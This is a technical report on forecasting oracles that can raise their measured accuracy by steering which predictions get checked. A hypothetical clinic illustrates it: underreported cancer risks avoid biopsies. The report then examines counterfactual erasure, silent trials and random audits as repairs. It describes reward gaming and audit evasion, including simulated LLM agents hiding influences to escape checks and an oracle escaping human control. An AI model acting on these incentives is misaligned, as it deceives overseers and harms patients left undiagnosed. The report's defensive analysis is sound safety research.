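# Oracle incentives to steer which of its predictions ever get resolved

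## How a predictor can raise its score by affecting which questions are checked

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI system that only answers questions. People read its answers and decide for themselves what to do. The idea appeals to safety researchers because such a system has fewer ways to do harm than one that acts. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) traces the idea from a 2018 proposal by Armstrong and O'Rorke to the current "Scientist AI" programme of Bengio and colleagues, which aims to build machines that predict and have no goals of their own. The answers at issue are mostly probabilities, such as a 35% chance that a patient has cancer or an 80% chance of rain tomorrow.

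Forecasting systems built on language models already come close to this description. In *AlphaBet*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained the open model GLM-4.5-Air by reinforcement learning on 1,028 events from the prediction market Polymarket. The model searches a news archive cut off at a chosen date and gives a probability to each possible outcome. Its reward rises as those probabilities come closer to what happened. AlphaBet learned from events that had already finished, so nothing it reported could change which of them counted. An oracle in daily use could change which events count if people act on its predictions, and they have growing reason to do so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* finds several AI systems statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, the people with the best forecasting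 records.

### Scores that reward honesty

A question is resolved, or checked, when someone finds out the true answer and uses it to score the prediction. Measured accuracy covers only resolved questions, so it can differ from accuracy over all the questions people asked.

Two common scoring rules are the Brier loss and the logarithmic score. The Brier loss is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. An oracle that gives rain an 80% chance has a loss of (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if it rains and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the oracle gave to what happened. The same forecast scores ln 0.8 ≈ −0.22 if it rains and ln 0.2 ≈ −1.61 if it does not.

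Both rules are proper, which means that the honest report has the best expected score. For the Brier loss a little algebra is enough to show it. Suppose the oracle's information supports a probability q and the oracle reports p. The expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

The second term is zero only when p equals q, so any dishonest report worsens the oracle's expected score. The first term does not depend on what the oracle reports. It reflects how uncertain the question is, and equals 0.25 for a coin flip, 0.0475 for an event with a 95% chance, and 0 for a certain event, so even an honest and perfectly well-informed oracle scores badly on very uncertain questions.

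Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) note in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* that McCarthy stated one condition for this guarantee in 1956, which is that neither the forecaster nor the person who pays for the forecast can influence the event. Honesty also requires that the report not affect whether anybody checks the event, and this can fail even when McCarthy's condition holds.

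### A clinic that tests only above a threshold

In a hypothetical clinic, doctors use an oracle to decide who gets a biopsy. They test every patient whose predicted risk is at least 0.30, and nobody else. Of 100 patients, 50 have a true risk of 0.35 and 50 have a true risk of 0.95, and the oracle can tell the two groups apart. The clinic grades the oracle by its average Brier loss over the patients with biopsy results.

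If the oracle reports honestly, everyone gets a biopsy. The expected loss per patient is 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275 in the lower-risk group and 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475 in the higher-risk group, which averages to 0.1375. If the oracle instead reports 0.29 for the lower-risk group, the doctors send those fifty people home. The clinic gets no results for them, so it averages only over the higher-risk group, and the expected loss falls to 0.0475.

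| | Honest reports | 0.29 for the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Patients tested | 100 | 50 |
| Measured Brier loss | 0.1375 | 0.0475 |
| Brier loss over all 100 patients | 0.1375 | 0.1393 |
| Expected cases missed | 0 | 17.5 |

Measured loss falls by almost two thirds, and 17 or 18 people with cancer go home without a diagnosis. The oracle has no more information than before, and nobody's tumour has changed size.

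In the third row of the table, the false report is only 0.06 away from the truth, so even scoring the oracle afterward on a complete set of biopsies would show almost no change in its accuracy. The harm arises because the clinic's rule leads to opposite decisions at 0.29 and 0.35, although the two forecasts have nearly the same Brier loss.

Rules like this are common. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes thresholds on risk scores as a pervasive way for institutions to turn predictions into decisions. The closest formal match to the clinic is in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026), where a threshold on the model's own score determines which loan repayments or diagnoses anyone ever sees. The paper examines retraining on the visible cases, which can go badly wrong even when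 no incentive is involved.

### Changing the outcome, changing the check, and plain bias

The more familiar worry about oracles is performative prediction, where a prediction changes the outcome it is about. In a post on the Alignment Forum, Rubi and Johannes give the example of a trusted oracle that forecasts the stock market. People buy when it predicts a rise and sell when it predicts a fall, so either forecast comes true. An oracle selected for accuracy could then choose whichever self-fulfilling answer gives the lower loss, even if that answer is good for no one.

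In the clinic, unlike in the stock market, the oracle's report changes only whether a doctor looks for a tumour, not whether the patient has one. Rubi and Johannes come close to describing this effect on checking when they consider an oracle that cares only about predictions resolved within a short window. They write that such an oracle has an incentive to influence "whether and how" its predictions resolve. The clinic is an example of the oracle influencing whether a prediction resolves, and the stock market is an example of it influencing how.

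Measured accuracy can also mislead when forecasters have no incentive to distort their answers. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the benchmark's questions have resolved so far, and that these lean towards the shortest time horizons. Scores may therefore be a poor measure of long-range forecasting. But forecasters gain nothing by shading their answers, because a question about next week resolves before one about next year whatever probabilities they give.

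The cases differ in what would change if the oracle gave a different answer to the same question and everything else stayed fixed. If the event would turn out differently, the prediction is performative. If only the chance that someone checks the event would change, the oracle has the same incentive as the clinic. If neither would change, the sample of checked predictions may still be skewed, but the oracle does best by reporting honestly.

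### Facts nobody checks and outcomes that never exist

Statisticians and economists call the clinic's data problem "selective labels", though they have studied it without an oracle that tries to influence which predictions get checked. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the term, and its main example is bail. A court learns whether a defendant fails to turn up for trial only if a judge released that defendant. Researchers testing whether an algorithm would predict better than the judges therefore have outcomes only for released defendants, who are not a random sample.

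Lending works the same way. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls consulting for a microlending company that wanted to test a model against its human loan officers. When an officer had approved a loan that the model would have refused, the repayment record showed who was right, but when the officer had refused a loan that the model would have approved, there was no repayment to check. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, warn that accuracy figures built on such data may overstate a system's performance where it matters most, for instance if the people whom judges kept in jail would not have reoffended.

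In the bail and lending examples, a human selects the cases before the model is tested. The problem is worse with an oracle because its own answers help select the cases that determine its score.

The examples so far mix two kinds of missing outcome. In the clinic, the fact exists but nobody checks it. *Domain Constraints Improve Risk Prediction When Outcome Data Is Missing* (Balachandar, Garg and Pierson, 2024) studies a real case of this kind, using data on 54,746 British women aged 45 or under, about half of whom had a mammogram in the following ten years. About 3% of the women who had a mammogram were diagnosed with breast cancer. Each woman who went without one also either had a tumour or did not, and a scan would have given strong evidence of which.

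When a lender refuses a loan, there is no hidden fact about repayment for an investigator to uncover, because the applicant never received the money. Likewise, when a defendant is jailed until trial, there is no conduct on release to investigate. Conditional forecasts, which state what would happen under each of several courses of action, raise the same problem. The forecast helps determine which action people take, and the outcomes of the other actions never occur. Boeken and colleagues therefore define two kinds of correctness, one for conditions that can arise once people have the forecast and one for conditions that cannot.

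The remedy for an unchecked prediction depends on whether its outcome can still be observed. A doctor can order a biopsy next month for a patient whom the oracle rated at 0.29. But later inspection cannot reveal how a refused borrower would have behaved, so the only way to find out is to lend the money.

Medicine also has hard examples of the second kind. In *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined 2,497 patients in care after cardiac arrest. Nobody can know whether 1,429 of them would have recovered, because doctors withdrew or limited life support or another crisis, such as organ failure, cut treatment short. Three to five experts reviewed each of these patients and estimated the chance of recovery had treatment continued. These estimates are the best substitute available, but Shen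 and colleagues call them beliefs, not outcomes. The researchers also found that models with similar scores for ranking the patients with known outcomes could give quite different probabilities to the others.

The cardiac patients also show that the same events can produce either effect, depending on how the hospital scores them. A pessimistic forecast makes doctors more likely to withdraw treatment, and the patient then dies. If the hospital records that death as a failure to recover, the forecast has helped make itself come true, which is the stock market problem. The hospital might instead leave such patients out of the scoring because no one can know whether they would have recovered. The forecast has then prevented its own question from being checked, which is the clinic's problem.

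### The incentive in general

The incentive does not depend on the clinic's sharp threshold, though the threshold makes the gain easy to see. The following derivation is original to this report and needs only a standard theorem and the product rule.

Write S(p, q) for the expected score of reporting p when the honest probability is q, with higher scores better, so that a Brier loss enters with a minus sign. Write G(q) for S(q, q), the expected score of honesty. Wang and Yu (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules from Contracts to Markets*, set out the theorem, known as the Savage representation: every proper scoring rule comes from a convex function, and that function is G. For a yes-or-no question it gives

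S(p, q) = G(p) + G′(p)(q − p).

Where G is smooth, the slope of the expected score in p is G″(p)(q − p), which is zero at p = q. The usual reason to report honestly is that the expected score is highest at this point.

Now let r(p) be the probability that somebody checks the question when the oracle reports p, and let an unchecked question score zero. The oracle's expected score becomes V(p) = r(p)S(p, q), and its slope is

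V′(p) = r′(p)S(p, q) + r(p)G″(p)(q − p).

At the honest report the second term drops out and leaves

V′(q) = r′(q)G(q).

Unless the checking probability is flat at q or honesty has an expected score of exactly zero, the slope is not zero and some dishonest report does better. The accuracy lost to a small lie grows with the square of the lie, while the chance of a check changes in direct proportion to it, so for a small enough lie the second effect is always larger.

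Suppose the clinic drops its threshold and chooses patients for biopsy at random, with a probability that rises linearly from one half at a reported risk of 0 to certainty at a reported risk of 1. For a patient with a true risk of 0.35, the oracle minimises its expected loss by reporting about 0.256. This lowers the expected loss only slightly, from 0.154 for a truthful report to 0.148, and nothing in the reports would look suspicious. If the probability of a biopsy instead equals the reported risk, the best report for every patient whose case is at all uncertain is 0, so nobody gets a biopsy and the oracle's total loss is zero.

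The slope measures only the incentive for tiny lies, so it can miss gains from larger ones. Under the original threshold rule, the checking probability is constant on each side of 0.30, so the formula gives a slope of zero at 0.35, even though the predictor can gain by moving its report across the threshold. An audit of a checking rule has to look for both nonzero slopes and gains from crossing a threshold.

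*Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) studies a related case, in which forecasters value an early payoff more than a late one and one answer to a question can arrive sooner than the other. Their impatience multiplies the score by a factor that depends on the outcome, so a proper scoring rule is generally no longer strictly proper. In the clinic, the factor is the probability of checking, which depends on the oracle's report.

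### Why the sign of the score matters

The direction of the lie depends on the sign of G. Brier losses make G negative for every uncertain question, so each check lowers the oracle's expected score. If higher reports bring more checks, as in the clinic, the slope of the expected score at the honest report is negative, and the oracle gains by reporting too low.

Suppose the clinic turns the loss into a positive score by subtracting it from 1, and adds up the scores. In ordinary forecasting, adding a constant to every score doesn't change the ranking of reports, but here it reverses the oracle's incentive. Take a patient with a true risk of 0.25. The honest report leads to no biopsy and a score of zero. A report of 0.30 leads to a biopsy and an expected score of 1 − (0.1875 + 0.0025) = 0.81. The oracle therefore scores higher by overstating the risk, which sends patients for biopsies they should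 not have.

Rubi and Johannes make a similar point about how many questions an oracle will be asked in future. An oracle that maximises total accuracy does best with a rapid stream of easy questions. If it instead minimises total inaccuracy, it does best when people stop asking. In both settings, the incentive depends on how being scored on a question compares with receiving no score.

That suggests an obvious repair: pay the oracle some fixed amount k for each unchecked question, so that it neither gains nor loses by avoiding a check. The expected score becomes r(p)S(p, q) + (1 − r(p))k, and the slope at the honest report becomes

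r′(q)[G(q) − k].

For honesty to be safe at every q where the checking probability varies, G(q) would have to equal k at every such q. This is impossible because G is strictly convex for a strictly proper rule, so it can equal k at two values of q at most.

In the clinic, setting k = −0.2275 gives the oracle a penalty of 0.2275 for every untested patient. This exactly cancels the gain from leaving a patient untested only when the patient's true risk is 0.35 or 0.65. For a patient at 0.50, the expected loss from a biopsy is 0.25, so the oracle still does better by reporting 0.29 and taking the penalty. For a patient at 0.20, it does better by reporting 0.30, because that leads to a biopsy with an expected loss of 0.17, which is below the penalty. A fixed penalty that removes the incentive to underestimate risk for one group of patients thus creates an incentive to overestimate it for another.

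### Averages instead of sums

In the formulas above, the oracle's score is a sum over questions. The clinic in the worked example instead used an average over the patients it tested, as is done for most published accuracy figures. Using an average changes the incentive but does not remove it.

With many questions, the measured average is close to A, the expected total score of the checked questions divided by their expected number. The slope at the honest report for any one question is then proportional to r′(q)[G(q) − A], so an average works like a fixed payment with k set to the oracle's own current average. Adding a constant to every score moves G and A together, so the incentive depends on whether a question is harder or easier than the average of those already checked, not on the sign of its score. The oracle gains when hard questions go unchecked. It also gains when easy ones are checked,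 provided that the lie needed to get them checked lowers its average by less than including them raises it.

As the oracle keeps hard cases from being tested, its average loss falls, and more of the remaining cases would raise that average. When it predicts honestly, its average loss is 0.1375, so testing a patient with a true risk of 0.90, whose expected loss is 0.09, would lower the average. Once the fifty patients at 0.35 have gone home untested, the average is 0.0475, and testing the same patient would raise it. Each hard case removed therefore gives the oracle a reason to remove the next hardest, and it gets its lowest average loss by leaving doctors only the patients whose outcomes are most nearly certain to test.

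## Scoring only the answers that nobody reads

The oracle in the clinic gains by reporting 0.29 because doctors use the report to decide whom to test. Counterfactual scoring removes this incentive by scoring an answer only in episodes where nobody reads it. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) proposed it in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* for a more dangerous oracle. They assume that the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, that it would get its highest possible reward by escaping human control, and that at least one of its possible answers would lead people to let it out.

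Designers could make such a system harmless by always switching it off before anyone reads its answer, but it would then have no reason to give a useful one. Armstrong and O'Rourke propose rewarding accuracy occasionally, and only when the answer stays hidden.

### How an episode runs

An episode starts with a question about some quantity F. F could be a share price in three months or, for a yes-or-no question, 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The oracle gives an answer, o, and a random draw then determines what happens to it.

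With a small probability the draw produces an erasure event, E. The answer then goes to an automated system, and no human ever sees it. Once the outcome is known, the system takes the value of F from a source the designers chose beforehand and gives the oracle a reward of S(F, o), where S is a proper scoring rule. In every other episode, the oracle receives a reward of zero and shuts down. People read the answer and use it as they like only after this, when the reward is already fixed.

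*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) calls the two cases "read mode" and "reward mode" and draws a causal diagram of each. The state of the world has no effect on the reward in read mode, and the answer has no effect on the world in reward mode, so the oracle never has both a reason to influence the world and the means to do it in the same episode.

Those diagrams deal with influence over outcomes, but the same argument applies to influence over which predictions get checked. For example, doctors can't order or cancel a biopsy because of a prediction they haven't seen.

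### Why honesty becomes the best report

Let I_E be 1 when an erasure event happens and 0 otherwise, so that the reward is I_E S(F, o). If ε is the probability of erasure, the expected reward is

E[I_E S(F, o)] = ε E[S(F, o) | E] + (1 − ε) × 0.

The draw ignores the answer, so ε is the same whatever the oracle reports, and it cannot affect which report is best. That leaves the expected score given erasure. Nobody reads o in those episodes, so o cannot change F, and E(F | E, o) = E(F | E). Because S is proper, the best answer is

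o = E(F | E),

the value the oracle expects F to have if nobody reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke assume that the automated system always observes F, which isn't guaranteed in the clinic. Let c be the probability that someone tests a particular patient whose answer is hidden. Doctors may test some patients more readily than others, but c cannot depend on the report p. The checking probability in the score is then the constant r(p) = εc. Its slope r′(q) is zero, so the term that rewarded small lies disappears, and the oracle has no threshold to cross. This holds whether the scores are summed or averaged, because the oracle's answers no longer affect which patients enter the average.

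If the clinic biopsies everyone whose answer is hidden, reporting 0.29 for the lower-risk group slightly raises the oracle's measured loss instead of lowering it.

The result assumes that the oracle cannot predict or influence the draw, cannot tamper with the scoring system, and cares only about its reward in the current episode.

The choice of scoring rule also matters when the oracle picks the claim it is scored on. Armstrong and O'Rourke consider asking for the most likely value of some variable X and its probability. The oracle names a value x, and the system scores only the claim that X equals x, so the answer determines what the system checks even though no human reads it. Their scoring rule is S(F, o) = g(o) + (F − o)g′(o), where o is the stated probability, F is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and g is convex and increasing. If the oracle honestly reports a probability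 q, its expected score is g(q), which is highest for the most likely value. The Brier loss would not work, because its expected value, q(1 − q), is as low for a claim that is almost certainly false as for one that is almost certainly true. The oracle could therefore name an absurd value, give it a probability of zero and get a perfect score.

### An experiment with 26 companies

Armstrong and O'Rourke illustrated the design with a small simulation. An oracle predicts the profits of 26 fictional companies, numbered 1 to 26. If nobody sees the prediction, company i makes a profit of 26 − i. If the prediction is public, investors and customers react, and the profit becomes 70% of that figure plus 60% of the oracle's prediction. A company that would have made 6 therefore makes 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 when the oracle publicly predicts 6.

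The oracle was a neural network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, and it learned only from erased episodes. Its squared error fell to zero in those episodes but not in the public ones, because it had learned what profits would be without its prediction. Once it predicts those profits perfectly, each public profit is 30% higher than predicted, so the average squared error in public episodes is about 19 if every company comes up equally often.

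In this simulation, a prediction of 1.75 times the hidden profit stays true after publication. For the company that would have made 6, that is 10.5. An oracle scored on public episodes could move towards this prediction, but the counterfactual oracle has no incentive to.

The simulation confirms the algebra but is weak evidence about a system that can manipulate people. The network could not plan, and the public episodes gave it no feedback to exploit. Checking the answers was also not difficult in the simulation, because the scoring system received the profit in every erased episode.

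### Counterfactual scoring as ordinary machine learning

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano reached a similar scheme while working on a different problem, how people could supervise machines that decide faster than any human can follow. In *Human in counterfactual loop*, a system flips a biased coin whenever it needs human feedback. If the coin lands heads, which happens with a probability of, say, 0.001%, the system consults a person, who can take hours to reply. Whichever way the coin lands, the system predicts what the person would say after heads and acts on that prediction. If the system cannot predict the flip, this is a conditional prediction of the same form as E(F | E).

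Christiano keeps the real consultations because they give the predictor a concrete experiment to predict. He sees two limits on how rare they can be. A supervisor who steps in once a century may forget the job, and a weak predictor needs examples to learn from. A more sophisticated predictor could use related information, just as someone who hears "please be careful with those boxes" can guess how the speaker would react to a plan that involves dropping them.

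In *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano argues that the scheme is closer to standard practice than it looks. Developers usually label some examples, train a system on them and deploy it. The system can then fail because conditions change, or because the examples contained patterns that don't hold elsewhere. An obvious remedy is to keep labelling a random subset of live cases. Christiano adds that the subset should be chosen after the system has answered. If the system cannot predict the choice, the cases that count for training cannot differ noticeably from the rest.

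Wei Dai brought the two lines of work together in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*. In this restatement, an erasure event means that the current episode has become a training episode. A program compares the stored answer with the correct label using a simple distance measure. The answer stays isolated until the label exists, but whoever produces the label may see the question. The oracle keeps learning, so it can adjust as conditions change.

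Wei Dai's version makes the two protections easier to tell apart. Random selection stops the oracle from influencing which questions are scored, while isolation stops it from influencing the outcome or the label. Christiano's machine uses random selection but is only partly isolated, because it acts on its prediction even when the coin comes up heads. In the clinic's case, the report cannot change whether a patient has a tumour, so random selection provides most of the protection.

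Wei Dai also objects to Armstrong and O'Rourke calling their design safe. For example, an oracle might perform very badly while it adjusts to new conditions, or training might produce a system that pursues something other than its score in the current episode.

### Erasure in a model instead of the clinic

Real erasures deprive people of answers, so some researchers have looked for versions in which the answer is hidden only hypothetically. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) represents the oracle with a "twin network", a diagram containing two copies of the world. People read the answer in the actual copy, but the reward depends only on the counterfactual copy, where nobody reads it. The oracle therefore has no incentive to change the actual world.

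The twin network specifies what the oracle should optimise but does not supply the data, since nobody can observe the second copy of the world. For a concrete training procedure, Everitt and colleagues refer back to the scheme that alternates between read mode and reward mode, with erasures that really happen.

In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman (2021) builds the hypothetical into the oracle's own reasoning. The oracle learns a model of the real world from experience, then edits the model so that the people in it always see a blank screen. It chooses the answer that would best predict events in the edited world and displays that answer in the real one, so no real user has to go without a prediction.

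Holtman acknowledges that the oracle has difficulty learning to predict how people behave in front of a blank screen, because blank screens never occur naturally in its records. In his framework, Armstrong and O'Rourke's real erasures count as exploration, meaning actions a system takes to gather information. He suggests that a more sophisticated learner could also use occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the current question as a blank screen would.

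The same gap appears in the Scientist AI programme. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes asking for the probability of an event F on the assumption E that the system's output is deleted at once. This conditional probability, P(F | E), is P(F and E) divided by P(E). If E contradicts the training data, P(E) is zero, so P(F | E) is undefined and any answer can seem valid. Occasionally deleting an output for real keeps P(E) above zero.

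In the clinic, a planning model would let the oracle evaluate every possible report without waiting for a biopsy. But the model's estimates of tumour risk still have to come from patients who have been tested. If the clinic has never tested people with a reported risk below 0.30, editing the screen in the model won't supply their missing results.

### What the clinic must do with a hidden answer

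The same problem arises in the clinic when answers are really erased. Doctors choose whom to test based on reported risk, but a patient whose answer is hidden has no reported risk. If the doctors therefore test none of these patients, the automated system has nothing to score, which removes the oracle's incentive to be accurate along with its incentive to lie.

Armstrong and O'Rourke address this with a medical example. Asking the oracle whether a treatment will work gives useful information only if, after an erasure, people actually test the treatment and pass the result to the scoring system. They stress that the quality of the answers people read depends on how well the system scores the unread ones.

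It isn't enough for doctors to test the hidden cases they find suspicious. Suppose 100 patients look identical to the oracle, which puts each one's risk at 0.35. Forty have a lump that a doctor can feel but that is missing from the oracle's data, and their true risk is 0.65. The other sixty have a true risk of 0.15. The oracle's best report for the group depends on what the clinic does when the answer is hidden:

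| Practice after an erasure | Best report for all 100 patients |
|---|---|
| Test everyone | 0.35 |
| Test the 40 with a lump and leave the rest unscored | 0.65 |
| Test the 40 with a lump and record the rest as healthy | 0.26 |

In the second row the oracle predicts the risk among patients whom doctors choose to test, and in the third it predicts the chance of a diagnosis. The oracle has not manipulated anyone in either case. But under the clinic's rule a report of 0.26 means no biopsies for the group, so 35 cancers go undetected per 100 patients. Medical databases are prone to the error in the third row. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* points out that an untested patient's negative label may mean only that nobody tested for the disease.

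The clinic therefore has to commit in advance to a biopsy for every patient whose answer is hidden, including patients no doctor would normally refer for one. If it sees 10,000 patients a year and hides each answer with a probability of 1%, it will have to biopsy about 100 randomly chosen patients a year.

The commitment is harder to keep when the outcome would not otherwise exist. In *Contest*, a 2019 post offering $1,000 for good questions to put to an oracle, Armstrong imagines a funder choosing among a million AI safety projects. The funder promises that if the oracle's answer is hidden, it will pick two teams at random, pay both for a year and compare their work. The oracle can then predict which team would most consistently outperform others. Like the lender, the funder has to spend the money to learn the outcome.

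Hiding predictions is fairly easy when the outcome comes to light without anyone ordering a test. Hospitals already do this in what they call silent trials. For *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, researchers at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London stored length-of-stay predictions for 1,052 children's admissions over six months and hid them from clinicians. They could compare the predictions with the actual stays because a hospital records when its patients leave.

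A silent trial can also expose failures that earlier testing missed. *The silent trial* reports on a model that predicts obstructive hydronephrosis, a blockage that makes an infant's kidney swell. The model's AUC is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen infant with the condition above one without it. This fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. The researchers traced the drop to changes in the patients' ages, in which kidney was obstructed, and in the image format. After corrections, the AUC was between 0.85 and 0.91 on two further silent datasets.

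A silent trial hides every prediction for a fixed period, whereas erasure events continue at random while people use the oracle. This difference matters if conditions change after the trial, or if the oracle can distinguish a trial from ordinary use.

### How much data the erasures provide

Any positive erasure probability ε is enough in theory, because it multiplies the expected score of every report equally. But the oracle has to learn from a limited number of scored cases, and the Brier loss differs only slightly between nearby reports.

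For a patient with a true risk of 0.35, reporting 0.29 instead of 0.35 adds just 0.0036 to the expected loss, while the difference between the two reports' losses on a single patient has a standard deviation of about 0.057. The expected advantage of the honest report therefore reaches twice its standard error only after roughly 1,000 erased lower-risk patients. To get that many, the clinic would have to see 100,000 lower-risk patients at an erasure probability of 1%, or 100 million at Christiano's 0.001%. Larger errors take fewer patients to detect. About 90 erased patients are enough to distinguish 0.35 from 0.15 by the same standard, but the clinic's decisions depend on the smaller difference between 0.29 and 0.35.

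Raising the erasure probability provides more data, but more people go without a prediction that could have helped them. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) analyses this trade-off for medical risk scores. Its example is a score that predicts pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and helps doctors decide who should take aspirin. Aspirin lowers the risk, so a new model fitted to the treated women would underestimate the risk to similar women who don't take it.

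Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues propose withholding the score from a randomly chosen "holdout" group and fitting the next model to that group alone. Women in the group receive the best care available without the score, but doctors judge less accurately which of them should get aspirin, so more of them develop pre-eclampsia. If the group is too small, the next model is inaccurate for everyone else. Under simplifying assumptions, they prove that with a suitable group size the total harm in a population of N people grows at most in proportion to N^(2/3). At that rate, a population eight times as large has half the harm per person, so the method suits a national health service better than a single clinic.

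Like erasures, a holdout group provides training data about outcomes that occur without the score, but nobody calculates a score for its members, so there are no hidden answers to grade. Pre-eclampsia, unlike an early tumour, is usually detected in routine antenatal care.

### Answers about a world without the answer

Even with plenty of data, the oracle predicts what happens when nobody reads its answer, which is never the reader's situation. Armstrong concedes in *Contest* that the answer might not mean anything real to its users. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* goes further, arguing that if the outcome depends on what the questioner comes to believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world". Its author, Jobst Heitzig, would rather ask what will happen once someone has read the answer, and have the oracle report a set of probabilities when several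 answers would each come true.

The objection is weak in the clinic. The answer there affects only whether anybody checks, so E(F | E) is the number the doctor wants.

For some decisions, people want the counterfactual figure even though the answer changes the outcome. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors treat more intensively when the predicted risk is higher, a forecast of 30% could lead to mild treatment and come true. To decide how intensively to treat, a doctor needs to know the 50% risk without treatment.

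Entrants in Armstrong's contest put the same feature to practical use. According to *Results of $1,000 Oracle contest!*, the best suggestions for a counterfactual oracle had it report what humans would have achieved if they had done some difficult work themselves. In one entry, Wei Dai proposed asking the oracle for the best posts that would appear on the Alignment Forum over some future period if nobody saw its answer. If the answer is erased, researchers write their posts as usual, and the system scores the oracle on how closely it predicted them.

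The limitation is most serious when people want to know what will happen after they act on the forecast. Heitzig's example is a founder who asks how likely her startup is to succeed and knows her investors will also read the answer. A counterfactual oracle can predict only how the company would do if neither she nor the investors had seen the answer.

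## Random audits of answers that people do read

With random audits, unlike with erasure events, people read and use every answer. A random draw decides which answers somebody will also check. In the clinic, an audit is a biopsy for a patient the doctors would otherwise have sent home.

Random audits require extra testing. If 8,000 of the clinic's 10,000 patients a year receive a reported risk below 0.30, auditing 5% of them takes 400 more biopsies, mostly on people who turn out to be healthy.

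### What the draw has to guarantee

Audits work only if the random draw does not depend on what the oracle said. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, describe such a draw for a platform on which several language models propose answers and state their confidence. The platform acts on the proposals with the highest stated confidence. It sets every audit probability before it receives the confidence figures. Afterward, it uses fresh random numbers to draw audits from both the proposals it used and those it rejected.

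The clinic needs the same precautions. If it audited every twentieth patient, the oracle could learn the pattern, answer honestly for that patient and give any answer for the other nineteen. If it never audited patients under 40, the oracle could still keep any of them out of its score by reporting 0.29.

As with hidden answers, every patient drawn for an audit must get a biopsy. If a doctor sees a reported risk of 0.02 and waives the audit, the probability of checking depends on the report again. That probability can differ between patients as long as it depends only on facts the clinic had before the oracle answered. For example, the clinic could audit 10% of smokers and 5% of everyone else.

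### Why unweighted audits leave the incentive in place

Suppose the clinic biopsies a random 5% of its untested patients and adds the results to those of its ordinary tests. If the oracle reports 0.29 for the fifty lower-risk patients, an average of 2.5 of them get an audit. Each has an expected loss of 0.2275 + 0.0036 = 0.2311, so the measured loss is about

(50 × 0.0475 + 2.5 × 0.2311) / 52.5 ≈ 0.056.

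An honest oracle still has a measured loss of 0.1375. The hidden patients are half of everyone the clinic sees but supply fewer than 5% of its results, so they barely affect the average loss. The clinic would have to audit more than 96% of untested patients to remove the oracle's incentive to hide them.

An experiment with language models seems to support the opposite conclusion. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer. A verifier checks a rating by altering that part three times and counting how often the answer changes. The model's loss is the squared difference between its rating and that frequency. The verifier can't check every part, so it might mainly check those the model rates highly.

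That rule gives an agent a reason to rate parts at zero, because parts rated zero are not checked. If altering a checked part changes the answer with probability Δ, even an honest rating has an expected loss of Δ(1 − Δ)/3, because three trials give only a rough estimate of Δ. Zhang and colleagues computed the best ratings for a simulated agent that maximises its expected score, and it rated 36.9% of the parts at zero to avoid checks. When the audits ignored the ratings, the agent was always truthful. Reserving 10% of the audit budget for checks that ignored the ratings made it truthful about 98% of the time, without any weighting.

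The 10% reserve worked because hiding an important part usually takes a large lie. An agent that rates a decisive part at zero has a loss of 1 if the verifier checks it, while an honest agent has none. In the clinic, however, a lie of only 0.06 avoids a check with an expected loss of 0.2275. The reserve needed in Zhang and colleagues' setting also rises when influences are less clear-cut. If every part has an influence of 0.5, their formula requires more than 25% of the budget just to make honesty better than rating everything at zero.

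They also asked five real language models to choose a rating. When the prompt listed the expected reward for each option, the models almost always hid under the first rule and told the truth under the second. When they had to work out the rewards themselves, the rules affected their choices much less.

### Two repairs

One repair is to score the oracle only on a uniform audit sample, which the clinic creates by drawing 5% of all its patients, whatever their reported risk. Patients above the threshold have a biopsy anyway, but their results count only if they are drawn. Anyone drawn from below the threshold gets an extra biopsy. Every patient then has the same 5% chance of entering the score, and the oracle cannot change that chance.

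The other repair keeps all the results but gives them different weights. Inverse-probability weighting divides the score of each checked answer by the probability that the clinic would check it. If that probability is r(p) for a report of p, the expected score is

r(p) × S(p, q) / r(p) = S(p, q).

The checking probability cancels, leaving the ordinary proper score. Patients above the threshold are certain to have a biopsy, so they get a weight of 1. Audited patients below it get a weight of 1/0.05 = 20, because each represents twenty similar patients. A report of 0.29 for a patient at 0.35 now has an expected loss of 0.05 × 20 × 0.2311 = 0.2311, which is 0.0036 more than the honest report's 0.2275.

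| How the clinic grades the oracle | Honest reports | 0.29 for the lower-risk group |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | 0.1375 | 0.0475 |
| Ordinary tests and 5% audits, unweighted | 0.1375 | 0.0562 |
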